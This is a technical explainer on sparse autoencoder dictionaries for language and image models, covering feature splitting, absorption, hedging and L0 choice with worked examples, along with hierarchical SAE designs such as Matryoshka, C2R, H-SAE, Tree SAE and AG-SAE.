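The disagreement is smaller in practice. A missing general latent can be a defect of the dictionary even if the model has a real hierarchy, and Luo and colleagues keep general latents available by training dictionaries of several sizes together. Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting necessarily harmful, since the latents for "l" and "L" are easy to find and use as a pair. They worry more about absorption, in which a general latent remains but misses some of its cases without any obvious sign.

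Loosening the sparsity limit while keeping the width fixed would help distinguish the two views. If splitting hides a real hierarchy, a general latent should return and fire on all its children's inputs, provided that the strengths of parent and child vary separately. Composed latents should separate into sets whose members can combine with each other, such as colours and shapes. Latents that each cover a small part of a circle should be replaced by a few that are active around much of it. One would then have to add the recovered parent's direction to the model's activations and check that it affects all the children in the same way, including any left out when estimating the direction.

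Peng and colleagues' result for "a" is a partial version of this test, and it favours a real hierarchy. But prefixes nest by definition, and the researchers leave testing a language model's residual stream to future work.

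## Feature absorption: a general feature stops firing on special cases

Feature absorption is harder to notice than feature splitting, which leaves the dictionary without the general latent. In absorption, the general latent remains, fires on most of the right inputs and has a sensible label, but it doesn't fire on some special cases for which the dictionary has a narrower latent. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a latent for female names that doesn't fire on "Lily" because another latent is specific to that name.

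*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* defines absorption with sets. Let $C$ be the inputs that fall under the child concept, $\theta$ the inputs that activate the parent latent, and $\mu$ the share of all inputs that a set contains. Absorption occurs when

$$\mu(C \setminus \theta) > 0$$

or in words, when the parent latent misses some of the child's cases. This counts every miss, including those from a noisy encoder. Chanin and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, mean something narrower. In their sense, the child latent must also supply the parent's direction on the inputs that the parent latent misses.

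### Why silence is cheaper

Suppose a model represents a parent feature and a child feature with the perpendicular unit vectors $p$ and $c$. The parent is present on 25% of inputs. The child is present on 5%, and only together with the parent. So 20% of inputs have the activation $p$, 5% have $p + c$, and the rest have neither feature.

One dictionary has latents along $p$ and $c$. Another has latents along $p$ and $p + c$, with the latter scaled to length 1. The table gives the parent latent's activation, then the child latent's.

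| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither feature | 75% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| parent only | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| parent and child | 5% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| **Average number of active latents** | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| **Average sum of activations** | | 0.30 | 0.271 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. It is lower for the absorbing dictionary, which uses 17% fewer active latents and has a 10% lower sum of activations.

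An encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the parent latent reads the activation along $p - c$, it computes

$$(p - c)\cdot p = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (p - c)\cdot(p + c) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The parent latent therefore fires when the parent occurs alone and never when the child is present. The child latent reads along $\sqrt{2}\,c$, so its activation is 0 when the parent occurs alone and 1.41 when the child is present.

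Once the child latent points along $p + c$, the parent latent must not fire on the child's cases. If the parent's encoder still pointed along $p$, it would fire on them, and the dictionary would return $2p + c$, with a squared error of 1. The parent's decoder direction is still exactly $p$, so someone who examined only the decoder would not notice the missing activations.

### From a correct dictionary to a distorted one

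A cheaper dictionary matters only if training can reach it. Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily along a path from the correct dictionary to the absorbing one. They describe the path with a number $\delta$ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption):

| | Encoder reads along | Decoder writes along |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| Child latent | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

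When both features are present, the parent latent has the activation $1 - \delta$ and the child latent has the activation 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1 - \delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. The average sum of activations, with the frequencies above, is $0.20 + 0.05(2 - \delta) = 0.30 - 0.05\delta$. It falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as absorption increases. Because the reconstruction error is always zero, this holds however small the weight on the sparsity penalty is.

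The proof makes the saving look larger than it usually is, because the child's decoder direction grows from length 1 to length 1.41 along the way. SAE training commonly fixes these lengths, since an SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty just by lengthening its directions and lowering its activations. With the length fixed, the average sum is

$$0.20 + 0.05\left[(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right]$$

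This is 0.300 at $\delta = 0$, 0.281 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 0.271 at $\delta = 1$. It still falls as $\delta$ increases, so the conclusion holds. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* cites a stronger result, a theorem from a research agenda by Lionel Levine. For two nested features and an ideal encoder, the best possible dictionary has one latent on the parent and one on the joint direction.

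Chanin and colleagues also tested this by training small SAEs on artificial data with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the SAE learned the absorbing pattern for that pair and still recovered the other two features. A TopK-style SAE with no explicit sparsity penalty also learned absorption on a set of 12 features. This kind of SAE limits how many latents can be active, so leaving a parent latent off allows another to be used.

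Results can differ on larger artificial problems. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase* describes SAEs trained on 256 features in 64 dimensions, with up to 128 parent–child pairs. None of the 200 main training runs or 3,300 faster ones recovered all the features or produced a latent that met the criterion for a merged pair. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly by using many more latents per input than the input had features, 12 to 28 times as many in the main runs with 256 latents. The result hardly changed even when every feature belonged to a nested pair.

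These data were crowded, with about eight features present at once when none were nested, and the SAEs used the plain ReLU design. The result limits what the proof can predict but doesn't refute it. Absorption distorts latents that roughly match features, and an SAE can fail to learn such latents in the first place.

### The latent that missed "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by studying the first letter of a token, which can be checked against the token's spelling. The hierarchy is also strict, since the token "short" always starts with S. They gave Gemma-2-2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activations at that word.

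In one Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short" with a leading space, although a linear probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. A researcher who ignored latents with low similarity to the probe would miss latent 1085.

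This arithmetic doesn't show that the model uses the S component of latent 1085. To test whether it does, the researchers ran two ablations, experiments that remove part of the model's computation and measure the effect. They scored the model's answer as the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters.

1. They set each active latent to zero in turn. Removing latent 1085 lowered the score by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.
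2. They first deleted the probe's direction from latent 1085 and then repeated the test. Removing the rest of the latent no longer had a significant effect.

The first ablation shows that latent 1085 matters for spelling "short". The second shows that this effect comes from its S component rather than anything else it encodes about the word. Together they rule out the possibility that latent 6510 is correctly inactive because the model doesn't represent "starts with S" on this token.

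Absorption also affects attempts to control the model. In another experiment, the researchers switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for a random one. In the best SAEs this often changed the model's answer, but the effect varied widely between tokens. It was complete for some and absent for others, as we'd expect if other latents represented the first letter of the second group.

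### Measuring absorption across dictionaries

One missed word could be a curiosity, so Chanin and colleagues turned the case into a metric. For each letter, they:

1. used k-sparse probes to find the main latent, or the set of latents if the concept had split;
2. collected the tokens that the linear probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents fired;
3. estimated the effect of ablating each latent on those tokens;
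4. counted an absorption if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and led the next latent by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly. If a probe correctly identified 1,000 tokens starting with S, the main latents missed 150 of them, and 60 of those met the last condition, the rate would be 6%. The other 90 misses would still make the latents worse detectors, but they wouldn't count as absorptions.

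The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and ones they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The SAEs included both penalty-based and TopK designs. The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with a lower L0. It also varied widely from letter to letter, so a low average doesn't mean a particular latent is reliable.

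These rates are probably underestimates. The metric excludes cases where several latents share the parent's direction, and cases of soft absorption, where the parent latent still fires but only weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect.

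No SAE's best single latent matched the linear probe's F1 score. Letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 were usually right when they fired but missed many cases. In SAEs with a high L0, they caught more cases but also fired wrongly more often.

The probe had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples of the concept, while the SAE had no labels. Still, the activations contain a direction that separates the letter's tokens well, including "short", so much of the missing recall comes from how the dictionary divides the activations rather than from the model.

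### The opposite error in narrow dictionaries

Using a narrower dictionary to reduce absorption creates a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has too few latents to represent correlated features separately, a latent that should represent one feature mixes in some of another. They call this feature hedging.

If the example above allows only one latent for $p$ and $c$, a latent along $p$ reconstructs the parent perfectly but misses the child, so its average squared error is 0.05. The direction with the lowest error is roughly $p + 0.24c$. It reconstructs the parent slightly worse and the child's cases much better, which lowers the average error to 0.038. In a trained single-latent SAE with the same frequencies, the child's component was about a quarter of the parent's.

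A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here. The child never occurs without the parent, so mixing the parent into the child's latent doesn't make that latent fire more often. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one mixes in a *negative* amount of the other.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity penalty or limit | reconstruction error |
| Latents available | one for each feature | too few for all the features |
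| Effect on the parent latent | encoder subtracts the child, decoder stays correct | encoder and decoder both add some of the child |
| As the dictionary grows | gets worse | gets better |

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that feature's component. They measured this change and subtracted the amount expected from random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but it remained above zero at 65,536.

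In one case, they added a single latent, which came to represent links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. A "rel" attribute can also describe things other than style sheets, so the old latent seems to have been a parent that had mixed in one of its children.

A parent latent therefore tends not to fire on its children's cases in a wide dictionary, and tends to be biased toward some children in a narrow one. Changing the width reduces one error but increases the other. Designs that reduce absorption by training small dictionaries inside large ones still have some of the hedging seen in narrow dictionaries.

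### Setting L0 too low or too high

An SAE's L0, like its width, can cause it to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, varied L0 on artificial data where they knew the average number of features present. When the data had five features, with two present on average, an SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct dictionary but trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that dictionary, and four latents took on some of the fifth feature, which was correlated with theirs.

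This happens because a correct dictionary reconstructs badly when it can't use enough latents. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, the researchers limited L0 to 5. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and by that measure they would have rejected the correct dictionary.

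An L0 of 18 also produced some mixed latents, but many stayed correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected all of them. An SAE that started with too high an L0 could recover when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered it to 11, but one that started with too low an L0 couldn't recover fully after they raised it. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

The right L0 wouldn't necessarily prevent absorption. The features in these tests were correlated but did not form strict hierarchies. In the example with $p$ and $c$, the true average is 0.30 active latents. An SAE with that L0 could represent $p$ and $c$ with separate latents, but the absorbing dictionary would also stay within the limit and reconstruct everything perfectly. The correct L0 therefore removes the advantage of absorption but doesn't favor the correct dictionary.

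### Another phenomenon with the same name

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word "absorption", but for nearly the reverse of what happened to "short". In *HiPACE*, child concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapse into one shared direction for fruit, so the parent still has a latent but the children no longer have their own. In Chanin and colleagues' sense, the child still has its own latent, and the parent latent does not fire on some inputs where it should.

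*HiPACE* offers a formula for when the collapse is worthwhile. Each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the family's shared direction, $r_i$ is what distinguishes that child, and $\alpha$ is the size of the difference. All the $v$ and $r_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles. If $k$ children are present, the activation is

$$x = kv + \alpha\,(r_1 + \dots + r_k)$$

The penalty here is $\lambda$ for each active latent, whatever its strength. Using one latent per child gives a perfect reconstruction and costs $\lambda k$. Using only the shared direction costs $\lambda$ for one latent, plus a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$ for the lost differences. The shared direction is cheaper when

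$$\lambda > \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and two fruits present, the shared direction gives a lower loss than two child latents when $\lambda$ is above 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the loss is 1.1 with the shared direction and 1.2 with the child latents. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the losses are 0.9 and 0.8. With five fruits, the boundary falls to about 0.31. With only one fruit, the shared direction never gives a lower loss, because it doesn't reduce the number of active latents.

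The formula also applies to absorption in the original sense. A dictionary that kept the hierarchy would use the fruit latent plus a refinement for each child present. Its loss would be $\lambda(k + 1)$, always $\lambda$ more than with the child latents alone. If it used the fruit latent with only some of the refinements, either the child latents or the shared direction would still give a loss at least as low at every $\lambda$. So in this model, the penalty may favour the children or the parent, but never both levels together.

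The evidence for the boundary is stronger on artificial data than in a real model. Direct calculations matched the formula in all 30 settings, but this mainly checks the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside refinements, although this isn't the most efficient code according to the theory.

Zhang and colleagues preregistered a prediction that, in the language model Pythia-160m, a family's estimated boundary would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with how often one latent dominated the family's members. The correlation was instead +0.41, which they traced to differences in family size. They then developed another measure, which compares how well decoder directions match a family's shared direction with how well they match its individual children. On families they had set aside, this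 measure gave correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, and these correlations did not appear in randomly assembled families.

This suggests that the dictionaries reflect real word families, but it doesn't show a switch at the predicted boundary, because the researchers never varied the sparsity of the real SAEs across that boundary. Adding the parent's direction to the model's activations changed its predictions by exactly as much as adding a child's, so the experiment couldn't isolate the parent's effect.

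Their check for hedging would not detect it. They rule hedging out because the encoder and decoder directions of the main latents are similar, with a median cosine of 0.94, but hedging changes both directions in the same way, which would leave them similar. A mismatch between the two directions is characteristic of absorption in the original sense.

### The verdict for is-a relations

A flat dictionary can express an is-a hierarchy by using separate latents for the parent $p$ and the child $c$, but the usual training objective discourages this. Because $c$ implies $p$, firing the parent latent alongside the child latent increases the sparsity penalty without adding information.

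How much absorption training produces depends on the settings. Peng and colleagues' general latent for "a" returned in their largest dictionaries, although other experiments found that wider SAEs absorb more. A looser sparsity limit may explain the difference, since those dictionaries could use four times as many latents per input and both groups found that a tight limit increases absorption. Peng and colleagues' result shows that absorption isn't inevitable for every parent feature, but no SAE in the first-letter experiments was free of it.

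Absorption can also hide the hierarchy from tests based on firing patterns. In the absorbing dictionary, the parent latent fires on none of the child's inputs, so activation coverage is 0% instead of the ideal 100%. The two latents look like mutually exclusive categories, and the firing test would reject a true is-a relation. A careful researcher could still find the link in the child latent's decoder direction, which contains the parent's.

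### Do wholes disappear from their parts?

The calculation assumed only that the child feature never occurs without the parent, not that the child is a *kind* of the parent. In the invented photographs from the comparison of is-a and part-of, every beak appears on a bird, so the penalty would favour a "beak" latent that also carries the bird direction and a "bird" latent that does not fire when a beak is visible. With collections, the whole can absorb the part instead. Every forest contains trees, so a "forest" latent could absorb "tree", and the "tree" latent would then not fire on forests.

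Most parts don't imply their wholes so strictly. Only 75% of the photographs with wheels also show cars. If the "wheel" latent carried the car direction, it would wrongly add some car to every bicycle, which increases the reconstruction error. This works against absorption but doesn't prevent it completely. Suppose the "wheel" latent points along wheel $+\ \delta\,$car, for a small $\delta$. Each photograph with both saves about $\lambda\delta$ in penalty, while each photograph with only a wheel adds a squared error of about $\delta^2$. The best compromise is roughly

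$$\delta \approx \frac{\lambda}{2} \times \frac{\text{photographs with both}}{\text{photographs with a wheel but no car}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 0.05 × 90/30 = 0.15. The "car" latent would still fire when a wheel is visible, at about 0.85 of its proper strength. The same formula gives 0.2 for leashes and dogs, although a leash isn't part of a dog.

Experiments on artificial data are consistent with this picture. Chanin and colleagues let a child feature occur without its parent 5% of the time. The parent latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present and at 1.00 when the parent was alone. In the hedging experiments, two features with a much weaker correlation showed no such distortion once the SAE had a latent for each.

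No comparable test on a real model covers parts, and the first-letter method would need some changes. An image SAE takes one patch at a time as input, so the relevant frequencies are counted over patches. If nearly all the wheels in a collection belong to cars, and the model represents each of their patches as "on a car", the "car" latent could fail to fire on the wheel patches. The latent for the landing gear of a Boeing 737 might be an example, with the 737 direction absorbed into a latent for a part, but the network itself might equally represent that combination. One way to investigate would be to delete the 737 direction from that latent and repeat the ablation, as the researchers did with "short".

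## Dictionaries trained to hold a hierarchy

A standard SAE absorbs parent features because this lowers its sparsity penalty without worsening reconstruction. Researchers have tried to remove this advantage by changing the loss or the encoder. Some designs still produce a flat list but keep its general latents from being absorbed. Others also record which latents belong under which.

The earlier example shows what each change achieves. The parent feature $p$ occurs on 25% of inputs and the child feature $c$ on 5%. The correct latents point along $p$ and $c$, while the absorbing latents point along $p$ and $p + c$.

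### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several dictionaries at once, each nested inside the next like a Russian doll. The smallest consists of the first $m_1$ latents, the next of the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full width. The loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

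$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. Early latents contribute to every reconstruction, while late latents contribute only to those that use the most latents. If an early "animal" latent stopped firing on dogs because a late "dog" latent covered them, the small dictionaries would reconstruct dogs badly because they don't include the "dog" latent.

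In the example, the small dictionary contains only the parent latent. The table uses $\lambda = 0.1$ and counts the sparsity penalty once for each dictionary, as Bussmann and colleagues did in their experiment on artificial data.

| | Correct latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, parent latent alone | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Average error, both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty, both dictionaries | 0.055 | 0.047 |
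| **Total** | 0.105 | 0.147 |

The absorbing latents still have the lower penalty, but the small dictionary now returns nothing when the child is present, and the resulting error outweighs that advantage. However, the correct latents aren't quite the best. Without the penalty, the total error falls from 0.050 to 0.044 if the first latent tilts to about $p + 0.12c$ and the second supplies the rest. This is feature hedging, at half the strength it has with only one latent.

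In a small language model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found latents for the names "Lily" and "Sue" and a latent for female names that still fired on both. Their larger test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The baseline was a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so L0 is fixed only on average. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the baseline. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter, compared with three for the baseline.

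The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, two percentage points less than the baseline, and took about 50% longer to train. In further tests with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, most of its scores held steady or improved with width, while those of other designs often got worse, so absorption doesn't have to increase as a dictionary gets wider.

A latent's position in this dictionary carries some information, since moving it from the first group to the last changes the loss. But nothing in the dictionary links "Lily" to "female names".

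### Matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change the encoder instead. A standard encoder computes every latent's activation directly from the input. Their MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks latents one at a time. It starts with the residual $r = x$ and repeats three steps:

1. Find the latent whose direction $d_j$ has the largest dot product with $r$.
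2. Set that latent's activation to $d_j \cdot r$.
3. Subtract $(d_j \cdot r)\,d_j$ from $r$.

After each round, the residual is orthogonal to the direction just used. The design is meant for the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed, in which a child is its parent plus an orthogonal refinement. Costa and colleagues call a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if directions at different levels are orthogonal, while those at the same level may overlap. When they varied the overlap within levels of an artificial tree, only MP-SAE recovered both that overlap and the orthogonality between levels.

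But the algorithm doesn't prevent absorption. Suppose the input is $p + c$ and the dictionary is the absorbing one. The input's dot product is 1 with the parent latent and 1.41 with the child latent, so the encoder picks the child latent. The residual is then zero, so the parent latent doesn't fire. The correct dictionary also reconstructs the input perfectly, but it takes two steps. If steps are limited, the absorbing dictionary has the same advantage as before.

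*Tree SAE* also compared several designs on GPT-2 Small and found that MP-SAEs reconstructed activations best but had clearly more absorption and splitting than ordinary TopK SAEs. A user can add steps to an MP-SAE after training without increasing the reconstruction error, but the encoder has to compare the residual with the whole dictionary at every step.

### A penalty on similar latents

A standard sparsity penalty looks at one input at a time. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, add a penalty that looks at a whole batch. For each latent $i$, they find the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and compute

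$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\big)$$

where $Z_i$ lists the latent's activations across the batch and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if it is negative. The penalty is the average of this quantity over all latents.

The norm $\lVert Z_i \rVert_2$ is the square root of a sum of squares, so if a latent is already active on many inputs, activating it on a few more raises the norm only slightly. In a batch of 100 inputs with the example's frequencies, the correct parent latent is active on 25 inputs at strength 1, so its norm is $\sqrt{25} = 5$.

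| | Correct latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations | 30 | 27.1 |
| Sum of the two norms | 7.24 | 7.63 |
| Cosine similarity | 0 | 0.71 |
| C2R penalty | 0 | 3.8 |

Unlike the usual penalty, the norms discourage absorption, but only when it is strong. Their sum is lowest, at 7.07, when the child latent carries a third of the parent's direction. The similarity weight $\rho_{ij}^2$ also penalizes weak absorption, since it is zero for the correct latents and rises with any absorption. Jin and colleagues prove that the norms discourage absorption when it exceeds a threshold that depends on how common and strong the two features are. In their trained SAEs, 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs met this condition.

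On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, also with 65,536 latents, C2R reduced absorption and splitting compared with BatchTopK without making reconstruction worse. Matryoshka SAEs reduced them further but reconstructed less accurately. More than 99% of C2R's latents stayed in use. Computing the penalty only every fifth step kept the added computation negligible.

When Jin and colleagues applied the penalty to all pairs instead of only nearest neighbours, absorption fell sharply but reconstruction got worse. Even the nearest-neighbour version can't distinguish an absorbed parent from two separate features with similar directions, and the researchers warn that it may suppress some of those separate features. The penalty assumes only that a good dictionary avoids overlap, not that latents have any particular relation to each other.

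### Sub-dictionaries that open with their parent

A design can go further and make a child latent depend on a particular parent. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* does this in the H-SAE by attaching a small SAE to every latent of an ordinary one:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in K} \big( z_j d_j + U_j\, S_j(V_j x) \big)$$

The set $K$ contains the top-level latents that fire on the input. For each one, the matrix $V_j$ reduces $x$ to four or eight numbers, the small autoencoder $S_j$ reconstructs those numbers with a single sub-latent, and the matrix $U_j$ turns the result back into a full-length vector. This closely follows Park and colleagues' geometry. The term $z_j d_j$ is the vector for "dog", and the second term refines it to "corgi".

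For the input $p + c$, the parent latent fires and activates its sub-dictionary, where a sub-latent supplies $c$. Only a fixed number of top-level latents can fire on each input, but each comes with a sub-latent that doesn't count towards the limit. A top-level latent along $p + c$ would count as one latent, just as the parent latent does, so absorption no longer reduces the number counted. An extra loss term, with a weight of 0.1, trains the top-level latents to reconstruct the input without the sub-latents, which keeps them from only activating their sub-dictionaries.

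The researchers trained H-SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, with up to about 16,000 top-level latents and 16 or 64 sub-latents for each. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead, meaning they never fired on a million tokens. Absorption was lower than in TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level latents and rose more slowly with width. Reconstruction was also much better, but the H-SAE has many more latents in total and can use twice as many on each input. More impressively, this extra capacity adds little computation, because each sub-dictionary is used only when its parent fires.

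The top-level latents also seem more general across languages. The researchers listed the eight most active latents at the end of an English sentence and the eight most active at the end of its French translation. On average, 8.4 of the 16 entries appeared on only one list, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE.

The design restricts categories to two levels, gives each sub-latent one parent, and allows only one sub-latent per parent to be active at a time. The last restriction suits dog breeds, since a dog usually has just one. But it prevents the dictionary from describing a bird as both a female and a sparrow if both are sub-latents of "bird". The gate also doesn't ensure that a sub-latent is a *kind* of its parent. For example, one top-level latent for marriage has a sub-latent for divorce, and one for the Bay Area has a sub-latent for Stanford.

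In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tested a similar SAE on images whose concepts they already knew. They applied it to the internal representations of an image model that had labels only for broad concepts, then trained a new model to predict the concepts the SAE found. In artificial kitchen scenes, those concepts included ingredients, such as apples, and varieties, such as red apples. Predictions scored 0.80 on average for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These averages cover only the successes, because they leave out any concept whose best match scored 0.7 or less, but most of the varieties did have a match.

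### Parents as sums of their children

HSAE, the similarly named design from Luo and colleagues, treats a parent as something that its children can replace. It trains four SAEs of increasing width, each of which reconstructs the input on its own, and links each latent to at most one parent in the next smaller SAE. If $f_i(x)$ is what parent $i$ contributes to its reconstruction and $C_i$ is the set of its children, the loss includes

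$$\rho\,\Big\lVert f_i(x) - \sum_{j \in C_i} f_j(x) \Big\rVert_2^2$$

with $\rho = 0.01$ (a fixed weight, not the similarity in C2R). In addition, training randomly swaps 5% of the parents' contributions for the sums of their children's. Every 5,000 steps, each latent chooses the parent with the most similar encoder direction. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches go without a parent, since some features may not belong to any hierarchy.

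H-SAE treats "corgi" as an addition to "dog", so the two latents fire together in one dictionary. Under HSAE's rule, the "corgi" latent instead carries the whole vector for a corgi, and the "dog" latent is in another dictionary. HSAE's loss therefore models feature splitting.

In the example, suppose the small SAE has one latent along $p$ and the larger SAE has its two children. If the parent fires whenever it should, it differs from the sum of its children only by $c$ on 5% of inputs, an average squared difference of 0.05. If the parent is inactive when the child feature is present, the difference rises to 0.10, so the rule keeps the parent firing. But both figures are the same whether the larger SAE has the correct latents or the absorbing ones, because both pairs of latents have the same sum. HSAE can therefore keep a complete general latent in one dictionary while the next dictionary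 still has absorbing latents.

Luo and colleagues tested HSAE on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 50. On an absorption score where higher is better, HSAE scored 0.922 at the largest size and separately trained SAEs scored 0.844. At the smallest size, HSAE was slightly worse, at 0.983 against 0.988. The variance explained was almost the same at every size, with 71.0% for HSAE and 71.2% for the baseline at the largest. So the links reduced absorption where it had been a problem, although Luo and colleagues weren't trying to reduce it.

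HSAE doesn't force a parent feature to fire when its child does. Luo and colleagues say that a child can be active on an input where its parent isn't, and that it's unclear whether this comes from a fault in the method or from activations that aren't hierarchical.

### Children gated by their parents

*Tree SAE* makes that dependence strict within a single dictionary. It arranges the latents in two or four layers and gives each latent either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. If latent $i$ has parent $a$, its activation becomes

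$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if } f_a^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the parent latent doesn't fire, neither does the child, nor any of its descendants. Activation coverage is therefore 100% by construction.

Under this rule, the absorbing pattern reconstructs $p + c$ as zero. The parent latent is inactive on that input, so the gate switches off the child latent too. This gives a squared error of 2 on 5% of inputs, or 0.10 averaged over all inputs.

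The gate still allows soft absorption, however. The parent latent could fire at a strength of 0.1 while the child latent carries the other 90% of the parent's direction, and the gate would be open and the reconstruction perfect. Tree SAE also has a loss like Matryoshka's, which requires the first layer alone to reconstruct the input, then the first two layers together, and so on. This loss discourages soft absorption because, with only the parent latent in the first layer, that layer's average error is 0.05 for the correct latents and about 0.09 for the softly absorbing ones.

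A strict gate can also leave some children with too little training to be useful, because a child whose parent rarely fires will rarely fire too. Tree SAE therefore reassigns children during training. It adds up the loss on the inputs where each parent fires, then chooses how many children each parent should have so that the lowest loss per child is as high as possible. If two parents have total losses of 90 and 30 and share four children, the best split is three and one, which gives 30 per child. Only children that haven't fired for 10 million tokens move.

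The tests used layer 5 of GPT-2 Small with about 24,000 latents. Tree SAEs had roughly as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. At about 6,000 latents, they also did better than Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, but at about 49,000 there was little difference. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time. But even with reassignment, Tree SAEs had many more dead latents than other designs. The researchers attribute this to the rigid structure and suggest a softer gate.

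### Several parents at once

H-SAE, HSAE and Tree SAE allow each latent only one parent, so they can't put a single "bat" latent under both "mammal" and "winged animal". *When Trees Are Not Enough* (September 2026) introduces AG-SAE, which learns from the data whether a latent has no parents, one parent or several.

Adding links one pair at a time wouldn't be enough, because a latent can co-occur with many others for unrelated reasons. AG-SAE instead compares complete sets of parents. For a child latent $j$ and a candidate set $P$, it measures how closely the parents' combined contribution matches the child's on inputs where the child is active:

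$$S(j, P) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_j d_j - \sum_{i \in P} z_i d_i \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_j d_j \rVert^2}$$

A perfect match scores 1, and having no parents scores 0. A set of parents is chosen only if its score exceeds those of all its subsets and all other candidate sets of the same size by a fixed margin. The parents must also all be active together on most of the child's inputs, and the child must improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. This last condition excludes children that merely duplicate their parents.

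Training alternates between finding links and changing the dictionary. An extra loss term strengthens the current links, and a separate step reverses absorption by splitting the child's direction into its parents' directions and a remainder. In the example, the absorbing child latent has the direction $0.71p + 0.71c$ and an activation of 1.41. Moving the $p$ component to the parent latent adds 0.71 × 1.41 = 1 to the parent's activation and leaves the child with an activation of 1 along $c$. This turns the absorbing dictionary into the correct one without changing the reconstruction.

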